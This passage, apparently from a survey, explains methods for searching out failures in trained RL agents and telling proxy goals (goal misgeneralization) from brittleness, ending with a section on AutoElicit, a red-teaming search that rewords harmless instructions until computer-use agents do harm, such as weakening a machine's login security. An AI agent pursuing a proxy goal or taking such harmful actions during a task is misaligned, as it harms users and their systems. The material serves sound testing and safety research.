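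The researchers also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Random testing could not rank 36 of these versions against each other, because none of the 36 ever failed. The agent chosen using the guided estimates was over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, and the last version was not the most reliable.

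#### Would the weaker agents share the proxy goal?

The method assumes that earlier versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures, and Uesato and colleagues say that the method is not enough if the failures look nothing alike. This is a serious concern for proxy goals, because an untrained mouse misses the cheese by getting lost, most often on long routes, whereas a fully trained mouse with a proxy goal misses it by running efficiently to the corner. A predictor trained mainly on lost mice would select long, winding mazes, even though the most revealing maze might be an open one with the cheese three steps away.

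The training records may also contain no examples of the relevant failure. If the cheese was always in the corner, no version of the mouse ever failed because of its proxy goal. If one level in 10,000 had the cheese somewhere else, the records from a run like those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues would include about 156 such mazes. That might be enough for a predictor, since failures in these mazes would continue after other failures had stopped, but nobody seems to have tried it.

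Uesato and colleagues deliberately searched only within the distribution on which the agent trained. This makes sense for measuring the failure rate of a humanoid that will face the same range of poses after training. For the mouse at α = 0, the tester would have to draw levels from a wider generator, and the predictor would then have to assess levels unlike any it had learned from.

### Searching for the worst mazes

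In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. Such agents had recently matched average human performance on procedurally generated mazes. The researchers searched for maze layouts where a trained agent did as badly as possible. They counted a run as a failure if the agent did not find the goal, and they found failures even on mazes they describe as "surprisingly simple".

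An agent that navigates complicated mazes as well as a person should be able to navigate simple ones, so a lack of general ability probably doesn't explain its failures in these mazes. But a simple maze can still be unfamiliar. If the training generator nearly always produces narrow corridors, for instance, an agent may have little practice with open rooms and wander in one without pursuing any goal.

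The failures also transferred to other agents, including some with significantly different architectures. A failure that many agents share probably comes from something they have in common, such as the training levels, rather than from an accident in one training run. Transfer does not show whether the fault is a proxy goal or a missing skill, because agents trained on the same levels could share either.

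The transfer of failures between agents is a problem for PAIRED, which cannot detect a weakness that its two agents share. The result of Ruderman and colleagues suggests that giving the antagonist a different architecture would not reliably fix this. But transfer can save testers time, because levels that defeat one agent are a good place to start when testing the next.

### Genetic search and rules for faulty episodes

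Some programs search over episodes as well as levels. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a population of episodes, each recorded as a sequence of states and actions. It combines and alters them, and gives the better ones more chance to pass on their features. A separate model learns to predict whether an episode contains a fault, and its predictions guide the search.

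An episode pieced together in this way might never happen in reality. It is evidence about the agent only if the agent, starting from the same state, would choose each of the episode's actions. This is one reason STARLA assumes a deterministic policy. It also assumes the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions.

To make prediction easier, STARLA groups similar states together, on the reasoning that the agent does not tell them apart and so a tester does not need to. It divides the return that the agent's network predicts for each action by a constant d and rounds up. Two states belong to the same group if all the rounded numbers match. With d = 0.5, a state where two actions have predicted returns of 0.62 and 0.81 is in the same group as one with 0.55 and 0.95, because all four returns round up to 2 after being divided by 0.5. With d = 0.1, the two states are in different groups.

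This reasoning could backfire if the agent has learned a proxy goal. A mouse that ignores the cheese predicts the same returns wherever the cheese is. STARLA would therefore group two mazes that differ only in the position of the cheese, even though a tester needs to notice that difference.

Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of fault. A *functional fault* occurs when the agent enters a state that breaks a requirement, such as a car hitting an obstacle. A *reward fault* occurs when the agent's total reward falls below a threshold, such as when a car drives the whole way along a motorway at 25 miles per hour. They search only for functional faults, which they consider more critical, and leave reward faults to future work.

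A proxy goal like the mouse's would usually cause a reward fault rather than a functional one, because the mouse hits nothing and breaks no rule when it runs to an empty corner. Functional faults can come with a high reward, as when a car arrives sooner by ignoring stop signs. In that case the reward function is flawed, and the problem is closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralization.

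With the same number of episodes, STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing on two standard problems: Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Mountain Car, where it must drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Both are much simpler than the maze and driving tasks.

The researchers also looked at how to turn the search results from a list of levels into rules that describe when the agent fails. A rule such as "the mouse fails when the cheese is outside the top-left corner" would strongly suggest a proxy goal, although it wouldn't identify what the mouse is trying to reach. This rule would be possible only if the cheese's position were one of the features that rules can use.

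### The most likely failure

A tester may care more about the most likely failure than the worst one. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure by training a second program to disturb the system being tested. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies this method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour, and counts a collision as a failure. At each step, the second program chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and speed.

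The aim is to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Each disturbance with probability P adds a penalty of −log P, and a run that ends without a failure gets a very large penalty. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 (product 0.0025) get a lower total penalty than three with a probability of 0.1 each (product 0.001).

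These penalties can lead the search in the wrong direction. A good system fails only after a series of unlikely events, but the program is penalized more for every unlikely event and gets no signal about whether the series caused a failure until the end. The search may therefore converge on ordinary disturbances that never cause a collision. A common solution is to add a hint, such as a smaller penalty when the pedestrian ends up closer to the car, but a suitable hint is not always available.

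Koren and Kochenderfer instead adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm developed for games with very rare rewards. It stores points reached in earlier runs, picks a promising one, repeats the exact actions that led there and explores onwards. Without the hint, it found collisions in scenarios where two earlier search algorithms found none. A second stage started from the end of a known failure and worked backwards, searching for a more probable version. This stage also found more probable versions of failures that the other algorithms had found.

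When the fault is a proxy goal, the result depends heavily on where the probabilities come from. If they come from the training levels and α is zero, a maze with moved cheese has probability zero, so the search will avoid it. If they come from deployment, where the cheese could be anywhere, such a maze may be the most likely failure. The tester therefore has to know something about deployment before the search begins.

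### Keeping varied failures

A search for a single failure, whether the worst or the most likely, can leave a tester with one example and little idea of the pattern behind it. Quality-diversity search instead keeps a collection of levels. The tester chooses a few features and divides the level space into cells by their values, and each cell holds the highest-scoring level found there so far. A new level competes only with the one in its own cell, so many versions of the same failure cannot crowd out other failures, whereas they could in ACCEL's buffer.

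In the cheese maze, the tester could use one cell for each position of the cheese. A search for the highest regret would return just one maze, with the cheese beside the mouse. A quality-diversity search would find a high-regret maze for almost every position except the top-left corner, so the tester would know to investigate that corner. But this works only because the tester chose to sort mazes by the position of the cheese. If the cells were based on the number of walls and the length of the shortest route, nearly all of them would contain a failure and the pattern would be much harder to see.

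MADRID uses this kind of search to test a trained team in simulated football. It sorts match situations by features such as the ball's position and scores each one by the team's estimated regret. Here a failure is a situation where the team does much worse than a reference policy. A tactical mistake or poor execution would be enough to cause one.

### Predicting failures with a world model

The approach of Uesato and colleagues led to a series of methods that use surrogates, which are models that stand in for running the agent and take less compute. INDAGO trains a network on the levels and outcomes recorded during the agent's training, then uses a genetic algorithm or small step-by-step changes to find levels with a high predicted chance of failure. A later version, INDAGO-NEXUS, also searches for variety. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pass-or-fail predictor with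 a world model that predicts the whole episode.

DreamTest learns from the step-by-step records of the agent's training. To score a new level, it proceeds as follows.

1. It turns the description of the level into a starting state.
2. It predicts the agent's next action and uses it to predict the next state. It also predicts whether the episode ends there and, if so, whether the agent has failed.
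3. It repeats this until the imagined episode is very likely to have ended or reaches a time limit.
4. It weights each failure prediction by the probability that the episode ends at that step, adds up the results and averages over several imagined episodes.

For example, suppose an imagined episode ends at step 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the failure predictions at these steps are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4. The score is 0.02 + 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.54. The real agent and the simulator are not used until the search has chosen its levels.

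The researchers gave each method 50 runs in the simulator and counted the failures that were not already in the training records. The table compares the best search with DreamTest to the best search with any other surrogate, averaged over ten repetitions. Both searches used groups of ten models. The failure rates come from running the final agent again on recorded levels.

| Task | A level specifies | Failure | Failure rate | New failures, DreamTest | New failures, best rival |
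|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Target slot, starting position, occupied slots | The car collides or does not park | 1.4% | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | Starting pose | The body falls | 6.6% | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| DonkeyCar | Shape of the track | The car leaves the road | 12.8% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The improvements of 29% in Parking and 79% in DonkeyCar are statistically significant, but the 22% improvement in Humanoid is not. Random testing found at most four new failures in Humanoid and fewer than one in each of the other tasks. Random testing's DonkeyCar count is oddly low, because a 12.8% failure rate would give about six failures in 50 runs. Perhaps the random-testing generator produced easier tracks than those in the records.

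Imagining the episode helped most where the outcome depends on a long interaction with the surroundings. The researchers scored how well DreamTest ranked failures above successes, on a scale where a random ranking scores the failure rate and a perfect one scores 1. When they replaced the imagined episodes with a direct prediction from the same network, the score in DonkeyCar fell from 0.393 to 0.177. In Humanoid it barely changed, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the body will fall.

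The extra computation is modest for an offline test. One world model takes 20 minutes to an hour to train, and the group of ten can rank 3,000 levels in about 30 seconds.

One prediction test is particularly relevant to proxy goals. Xu and colleagues tested the Parking surrogates on target slots never used in training, which is similar to moving the cheese. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, DreamTest scored 0.63 at separating failures from successes, its lowest score on the five sets of unfamiliar levels. A much simpler surrogate scored 0.64. DreamTest learns to imitate the agent from its behaviour during training, which contains little information about what the agent will do when the target moves to a new place. Xu and colleagues suggest that future versions consult the real policy, which should help with this problem.

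#### Stale labels

The final agent may pass a level that it failed during training. Earlier evaluations of surrogates still treated the outcomes recorded during training as correct. When Xu and colleagues reran the recorded levels with the final agents, the outcome changed in 91 of 4,547 Parking levels, 845 of 10,658 Humanoid levels and 518 of 5,162 DonkeyCar levels.

These shares look small because the agent succeeds on most levels both times. The share is much larger among recorded failures. In Parking, 71 failures became successes, about three in five of the recorded failures for those levels. The share is similar in Humanoid and about two in five in DonkeyCar. Chance explains some of these changes, since the outcome of a single run can vary, and some recorded successes also became failures.

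Uesato and colleagues' results show that old failures can still be useful for training a predictor. But to find out what is wrong with the finished agent, a tester has to run it again before drawing conclusions from the records.

#### Rediscovered failures

A search that starts from known failures can score well by returning the levels it started with. In DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm guided by DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures already in the records and only 3.8 were new. Simply ranking a fresh pool of random tracks produced 12.2 new failures.

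Xu and colleagues think DreamTest's accuracy made the problem worse, because it identified the dangerous region around each known failure so well that the search stayed there. Less accurate surrogates gave noisier scores, which may have helped the search move on to other kinds of track.

A failure counted as new may still be similar to an old one. Two levels count as the same only if all their numbers match to four decimal places, so a level with a slightly altered bend counts as new. The researchers therefore also grouped failures by what happened during the episode, such as how the car drifted from the centre of the road. In one DonkeyCar comparison, the 3.8 new failures from the genetic algorithm covered an average of 1.1 groups, and the 12.2 from ranking covered 4.8. Failures in different groups may still have the same cause, because the groups are based on how a failure unfolds.

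### What counts as a failure

In many of these searches, failure means an unsafe event, such as a collision, a fall or leaving the road. A mouse that runs to the corner would pass all such tests, because it moves skilfully, avoids the walls and ends up somewhere harmless. A search for unsafe events, however efficient, can expose a proxy goal only if pursuing that goal happens to be dangerous.

Other searches count an unfinished task as a failure. Ruderman and colleagues record a failure when an agent does not find the goal, and Parking records one when the car does not park. MADRID's regret has a similar effect. Like regret, these definitions count both the mouse that runs past the cheese and the mouse that gets stuck at a wall as failures, so the tester needs further tests on the levels found to tell them apart.

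The crossing experiment shows most clearly that a system can fail without having learned an unintended goal. The search found collisions, but the car that Koren and Kochenderfer tested had never been trained, so it had not learned any goal. It followed a modified version of a standard driver model, a set of equations that determines how a car responds to what is in front of it.

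## Telling a discovered proxy goal from brittleness

Searching for levels where a trained agent does badly produces a list of failures, but the scores do not show why the agent failed. A mouse that runs past the cheese to the corner can have the same regret as one that gets stuck at a wall. To tell a proxy goal from brittleness, a tester has to look at what the agent did, form an explanation, and try it on levels that the search did not select.

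Whether a failure comes from a proxy goal or from brittleness affects what the designer should do next. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning from Ngo and colleagues that training can make matters worse if it makes an agent more capable in new situations but leaves the wrong goal in place. More practice in winding mazes would help the mouse that gets stuck, but would only help the corner-running mouse reach the corner faster.

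### From a batch of failures to a candidate proxy

Suppose a search has found 40 mazes where a mouse misses the cheese. A tester could work through them in six steps.

1. **Confirm that each level is solvable.** In a maze, a shortest-path program can do this. In other games, a person or another agent has to reach the intended goal at least once. The tester sets unsolvable levels aside, because missing the cheese there is no failure.
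2. **Check competence in matched levels.** For each maze, the tester makes a copy with the same walls and starting position but with the cheese in its usual training place, where the intended goal and any proxy learned in training should agree.
3. **Group the failures by what the agent reached.** One group is for episodes where it reached nothing in particular.
4. **State a candidate proxy.** It has to be precise enough to predict where the agent will go in a level nobody has tried.
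5. **Predict the agent's behaviour in fresh levels.** The tester writes the predictions down before running the agent.
6. **Vary one feature at a time.** This shows which feature the agent responds to when several fit the candidate.

The matched copies, which move the cheese to the corner, distinguish the bypass level from the stuck level. In the bypass level, the mouse now collects the cheese on the fifth step, the best possible result. In the stuck level, it gets stuck at the same wall as before, so the position of the cheese doesn't explain its failure.

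Success in the matched copy does not prove that the mouse has a proxy goal. A network trained only with cheese in the corner might navigate perfectly when the cheese is there and wander aimlessly when it is anywhere else. The definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* requires the agent to be robustly capable in the new situations as well as the training ones. The tester therefore needs to know where the mouse went when it missed the cheese. If 31 of the 40 failed episodes end in the top-left corner, six in dead ends and three in scattered places, "go to the top-left corner" is an obvious candidate for the proxy goal. The other nine failures may be brittleness, since one agent can have both faults.

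Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked their agents for competence and proxy pursuit using averages over 256 levels of each kind instead of matched copies. The only agents that did badly on the usual levels were the keys-and-chests agents trained at α = 1, which had not trained on any level with few keys and many chests. On the distinguishing levels, proxy return was high where intended return was low, so agents that did badly on the designer's goal could still reach the corner or the dish.

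If a mouse misses the cheese in half of the levels and reaches the corner in half of them, these averages don't show whether it does both in the same levels. Recording the outcome of each episode would show this.

When an agent fails even in the matched copies, the tester needs another way to diagnose the failure. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes automated tests for agents that navigate by following instructions. The tests check perception, memory, planning and decision-making separately, then attribute each failure to the one capability in which the decisive error occurred. This could explain why a mouse gets stuck. But because the scheme assigns every failure to a faulty capability, it has no category for an agent whose capabilities all work but which pursues another goal.

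### Making the task easier

Another way to check competence is to simplify the task. If an agent fails after a game is made easier, the failure can't be blamed on added difficulty. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) built a large set of tests on this principle in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their program, HackAtari, alters Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory. It offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and most of them are simplifications. One variation stops the cars in a road-crossing game, and another removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player.

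To check that the changes made the games easier, the researchers recruited about 130 non-expert players. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. The agents, which had trained for 200 million frames, mostly did much worse. IMPALA's performance fell least among the standard deep-learning agents, but it still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games.

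Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts. In Pong, their clearest example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from that paddle. Maps of the screen areas that most influenced the agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, which wrongly suggested that it was tracking the ball. When the experimenters hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agent's performance dropped.

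The simplified games rule out difficulty as an explanation, but not unfamiliarity. A screen with stationary cars is easier for a person but may be unlike anything the network has seen. The comparison also favours people, who had 15 minutes to get used to the variation, while the agents had no further training. Some agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Colour changes barely affected these agents, but most changes to the rules of a game still hurt their performance, so confusing images cannot be the whole explanation.

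A drop in score does not show what an agent is pursuing. In Pong, a tester could hold the opponent's paddle at the top of the screen while the ball comes in low. If the agent's paddle repeatedly goes to the top, "stay level with the opponent" describes its behaviour well. If the paddle moves erratically, brittleness is more likely. In Kangaroo, where the player has to rescue a young kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues report that agents put fighting enemies ahead of the rescue. This may not be goal misgeneralization, since the game awards points for punching enemies.

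### Reaching an object by accident

An agent may reach an object only because the object was in its way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They put an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line into small mazes that also contained an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. In their tests with two visible objects, they therefore counted an agent as fully preferring one object if it reached that object first in 80% of episodes.

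Ramanauskas and Şimşek plotted each agent's preference against its competence, measured by average episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one about 96. The average can be misleading. An agent that succeeds in 4 steps in 60% of the mazes and runs out the 500-step limit in the rest averages about 202 steps, which makes it look worse than a random agent, although its median is still 4. They say that such cases were rare, but a tester can catch them by looking at individual episodes.

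A disagreement about CoinRun also concerns accidental success. In the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, the trained agent collected the moved coin 3.63 percentage points more often than the crude program that kept moving right. If the crude program played as many levels as the agent, chance cannot explain the gap, because the gap's standard error would be only about 0.3 points. The gap could reflect a weak interest in coins, or it could arise because the trained agent avoids monsters and lava, and so survives longer and passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues prefer the second explanation, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with an uncollected coin behind it.

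The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the scores. The replication's scores differ considerably from those of the original CoinRun experiment, and one of the original researchers confirmed to Armstrong and colleagues that the two experiments used different baselines. Testing more levels would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't explain it. The invisible-coin test by Shah and colleagues is more informative because it changes only whether the agent can see the coin.

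Armstrong and colleagues also tested their company's proprietary algorithm, which can help testers state a candidate proxy. It compares images from training with unlabelled images from the new levels and proposes different reward functions that fit the training rewards. In CoinRun, it proposed one reward for reaching the right-hand end and another for getting the coin. A person then chose between them by looking at an example image for each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent, and in at least one level it turned back for a coin it had passed. The result comes from a single game and from the company that sells the method, but with this approach testers don't have to think of every candidate themselves.

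### Why the levels have to be fresh

A search returns levels because the agent failed in them, so they give a distorted picture of its behaviour. Suppose a mouse fails at random in 2% of its episodes, whatever the maze. A search that tries 10,000 mazes once each will return about 200 failures. The mouse failed in every maze on this list, but if it plays them again, it will fail in only about four.

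Selecting for failures can also make an occasional behavior look like a strong habit. Suppose a brittle mouse gets the cheese in 80% of mazes, drifts into the top-left corner in 10% and ends up elsewhere in the other 10%. Half of its failures end in the corner, even though it goes there in only 10% of all mazes.

A tester who looks for a pattern after seeing the failures is also likely to find one. If a feature appears in half of all mazes, the chance that ten unrelated failures all have it is 1 in 1,024. With 200 such independent features, there is about an 18% chance that at least one appears in all ten. The tester could then mistake a coincidence for evidence of a proxy goal. Testing predictions of the agent's behaviour in new mazes would probably reveal the mistake, but rerunning it on the same ten would not.

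The Atari study has a similar limitation. Delfosse and colleagues chose the 15 variations for their comparison with people partly because most agents did badly on them, so the comparison is a poor guide to how often agents fail on simplified games in general. They also tested about 30 variations of 17 games, and every type of agent did worse there too.

### Weighing the two explanations

A tester can use fresh levels to compare the proxy-goal and brittleness explanations numerically. Suppose the tester draws ten new mazes at random and keeps the cheese away from the route to the top-left corner. The tester expects the mouse to reach the corner in each maze with probability 0.9 if the corner is its proxy goal, and 0.1 if it is merely brittle. The mouse reaches the corner in 8 of the 10 mazes.

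Each arrival is nine times as likely under the proxy explanation, and each failure to arrive is nine times as likely under brittleness. Together, the results favour the proxy by

(0.9 / 0.1)⁸ × (0.1 / 0.9)² = 9⁶ = 531,441 to 1.

Even a tester who initially thought brittleness was a thousand times as likely as the proxy goal should now favour the proxy goal by about 531 to 1.

This strength depends heavily on the figure of 0.1. A mouse that ran up and to the left throughout training may drift that way whenever it is confused. If a brittle mouse would reach the corner half the time, the same eight arrivals favour the proxy by only 1.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 4.4 to 1. The tester can reduce this problem by choosing mazes where walls force a detour, so drifting up and left does not lead to the corner. The calculation also treats the ten mazes as independent. Ten edited copies of one maze would provide much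 less evidence, and if the agent is deterministic, ten runs of the same maze count as one.

Brown and Young looked for consistent preferences without naming a proxy in advance. Their model gives each object a score s, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The model predicts the agent's choices for pairs it has not seen. If an agent chooses A over B three times out of four, and B over C three times out of four, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, so it should choose A over C nine times out of ten. The scores predicted most of the pairs left out of the fitting. An agent that acted erratically in unfamiliar mazes would not be so predictable. The researchers also ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded how often the agent reached neither object within 200 steps, so the data can show a loss of competence as well as a preference.

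### Rival proxies that fit equally well

The calculation above compares one proxy with brittleness, so it cannot rule out another proxy that makes the same predictions. Suppose the level generator has always drawn a small door in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" and "go to the door" both predict that the agent will reach the corner with probability 0.9. The eight arrivals support both equally, and another thousand mazes of the same kind would not distinguish them.

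Moving the door would. In the diagram, M is the mouse, C is the cheese and D is the door.

```
 usual door        moved door

 D . . . C         . . . . C
 . . . . .         . . . . .
 . . M . .         . . M . .
 . . . . .         . . . . .
 . . . . .         D . . . .
```

Only the door differs between the two levels. In the level with the moved door, the corner, the door and the cheese are each four steps from the mouse, and no shortest route to one passes through another. The equal distances matter because an agent may prefer whatever is close. Suppose each proxy predicts that the mouse will reach its own target first with probability 0.9 and the other proxy's target first with probability 0.05. Each time the mouse reaches the door first, the result favours the door proxy over the corner proxy by 18 to 1. If this happens in three such mazes with different walls, the odds are 5,832 to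 1. The tester could run this only after thinking of the door or noticing that it had never moved.

The apparent preference for colour over shape in maze agents has rival explanations. Langosco and colleagues had found that an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which suggested that it was pursuing the colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed that the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. The two yellow objects were also slightly different shades.

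They rebuilt the game with pure colours, 5×5 mazes and no dead ends. This cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and observe more than 10 million episodes. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original result. When a green line replaced the red one, many preferred the line.

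They propose that the agents were relying on a colour channel. A computer image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow combines red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel or the green one. An agent that uses the red channel can't detect a pure green line, so it goes for the yellow gem, while an agent that uses the green channel can detect the line and may choose it. On black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. An agent's choice between these two lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

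So "it prefers yellow" would have described many of these agents poorly, although it fitted the first test well. The channel explanation is also incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

Retraining with a different seed could change the preference without reducing competence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line and found that only one was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than a random agent when both lines used a single colour channel, but clearly preferred purple lines. A diagnosis made on one agent may therefore be wrong for its retrained replacement, so a tester has to repeat the fresh-level tests on the agent that will be used.

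An agent's earlier training can suggest other candidate proxy goals. When Brown and Young trained agents on one target and then on another, the agents still valued features of the first target after the second stage, even when the second target lacked them. Someone who looked only at the final training task could miss these candidates.

### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning automates part of this work by estimating a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The behaviour usually comes from a human expert whose goal the program is meant to learn, but a tester could use a trained agent's behaviour instead.

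Behaviour in a single environment is rarely enough to identify the goal behind it. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and many rewards that are more plausible can also lead to the same route. Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a maze that contains three equally valuable goals. An expert that starts from the same square always goes to the nearest goal, so repeated observations from that square don't reveal the other two.

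Their method changes the maze between demonstrations. It keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions R and chooses the maze T with the highest value of

min over π of E_R[ V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T) ].

Here V* is the best possible return under R, and V is the return of policy π. The expression is the average regret of the best compromise policy, which has to act without knowing which reward is right. It is zero when one policy is best for every candidate reward. This is true of the mouse maze with the door in the corner, so that maze can't separate the two proxies. In the maze with the moved door, suppose the mouse has only four steps, the discount factor is 0.9 and the two proxies are equally likely. Any policy can reach only one target, so the best compromise loses 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.36 on average, and the method would choose this maze.

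In the three-goal experiment, the program could add obstacles to the maze and received two demonstrations in each version. It located all three goals after three rounds. The calculation resembles the regret used in searches for failures, but it is used to find levels where candidate goals would lead to different behaviour, whether or not the agent does badly there.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses environments by how much they would reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Earlier theory had shown that as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity in the reward, but not how to choose them efficiently. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly requests a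 demonstration in whichever environment would add the most information.

The researchers tested the method on sets of 100 small mazes with three goals of different values. When the program went through the mazes in turn, it needed 100 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that a version without the initial cycle reached in 20. The version with the initial cycle caught up after about 60 demonstrations, so the cycle was probably longer than necessary.

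The program often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert that cannot reach any goal moves at random in an open maze, which shows that no square it can reach is worth more than another. This qualifies the first step of the procedure for testers, because a maze where walls surround the cheese can still help identify a proxy even though it does not count as a failure. If the mouse goes straight to the corner in such a maze, that supports the corner explanation.

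These methods have several limitations for diagnosing an agent. Villin and colleagues prove that when no available environment reveals part of the reward, some error remains that more demonstrations cannot reduce. For example, if the door never moves, we cannot separate its value from that of the corner. The theory also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the experiments used environments small enough to solve exactly. Neither paper tests its method on an agent suspected of having a proxy goal.

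The assumption that the expert acts nearly optimally is a particular problem here, because the program will estimate a reward even for a brittle agent. It fits the reward that best explains whatever behaviour it observes. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees weaken by an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. An estimated reward is therefore only a candidate proxy, and the tester still has to check whether it predicts the agent's behaviour in new levels.

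### Habits that look like goals

An agent may also appear to pursue a goal when it has only learned a habit that works along its usual route. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes one way this happens, which it calls policy confounding.

In their main example, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a T-shaped maze. It must then go to the far end and choose the target of the same colour. The reward is 1 for the right target, -1 for the wrong one, and -0.1 for each step. The agent can remember the signal, but as it improves, it starts consistently taking the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. It can then choose the target from its position alone and ignore the signal.

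The experimenters then added ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one path to the other. Its average return over ten trials fell because it could no longer choose the right target after slipping. The agent's own choices had created the link between position and the correct target, which was not part of the original maze. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, the designers had built the misleading pattern into the levels. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five earlier studies reporting evidence of policy confounding. Suau and colleagues discuss some cases in which agents relied on a timer, their own posture or their previous actions.

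One objection to inferring goals from behaviour is that a learned rule for acting can look like a goal. When the agent slips from the green path and then heads straight for the purple target, it may only have learned to turn a certain way on the lower path, rather than to want purple. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly distinguish shortcut policies, which are rules for acting, from the shortcut reward functions involved in goal misgeneralization.

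One reply is that the two explanations predict different behaviour in new levels, so a tester can again compare them. If the targets swap places, an agent whose goal is purple should follow the colour, while one with the habit should go to the same place as before. The corner-running mouse may also have only a habit of moving up or left until it can do neither. A maze that blocks both directions at the start would test this.

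```
 D . . . C
 . . # . .
 . # M . .
 . . . . .
 . . . . .
```

The top-left corner is now six steps away, and every route to it starts with a step down or right, away from the corner. A mouse pursuing the corner should go around the walls, while one that only has the habit should stay where it is. The table gives four explanations' predictions for each of the three mazes.

| Explanation | Usual door | Moved door | Blocked start |
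|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: the corner | Corner | Corner | Corner, after a detour |
| Goal: the door | Corner | Door | Corner, after a detour |
| Habit: up or left until blocked | Corner | Corner | Stays at the start |
| Brittleness | No consistent result | No consistent result | No consistent result |

A complex enough set of habits could pass all these tests. But if the mouse reaches the corner from new starting positions and around walls it has never seen, a tester can predict its behavior by treating the corner as its goal, whatever is happening inside the network. These predictions are reliable only for the kinds of level the tester has tried. A policy that handles every detour in a 5×5 maze might still fall back on moving up and left in a larger one.

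## Searching scenarios for language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it run commands, edit files or send email, and feeds the results back to it. For such an agent, a level is a written scenario with an instruction, some files or messages, and a set of tools. The search has much the same parts as before. One model proposes scenarios, the agent acts in them, and a judge model scores the record of each run. The proposer then uses the score to revise the scenario.

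### Rewording harmless instructions

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces AutoElicit, which searches for benign instructions that lead an agent to do harm. It starts from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a computer desktop. In one task, the user asks for a new account with restricted access. After a small change to the wording, the agent turned on password logins for the whole machine, which weakened its security.

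1. A model reads the task and a description of the desktop. It proposes a plausible harm and a slightly reworded instruction that makes the harm more likely.
2. Three other models score the proposal. The harm has to be possible on that computer, and the instruction has to resemble a real request, allow a safe interpretation and not ask for the harm.
3. The agent carries out the instruction. One model summarises the run from the actions and screenshots, and a judge scores whether the agent did harm.
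4. If the score is too low, a model rewrites the instruction using the record of earlier attempts. Each rewrite has to pass the quality check before the agent runs it, and the program makes up to ten attempts.

Like ACCEL, the search makes small edits to an existing level. ACCEL's edits are random, but this proposer can read why the last attempt failed. Between 69% and 86% of the successes came only after the first wording had failed. The researchers started from 361 proposals, or seeds, covering 66 tasks. The table shows the share of seeds that led to a harmful run when GPT-5 rewrote them.

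| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% of 109 seeds | 60.8% of 194 seeds |
| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6% of 136 seeds | 67.8% of 171 seeds |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% of 60 seeds | 86.7% of 60 seeds |

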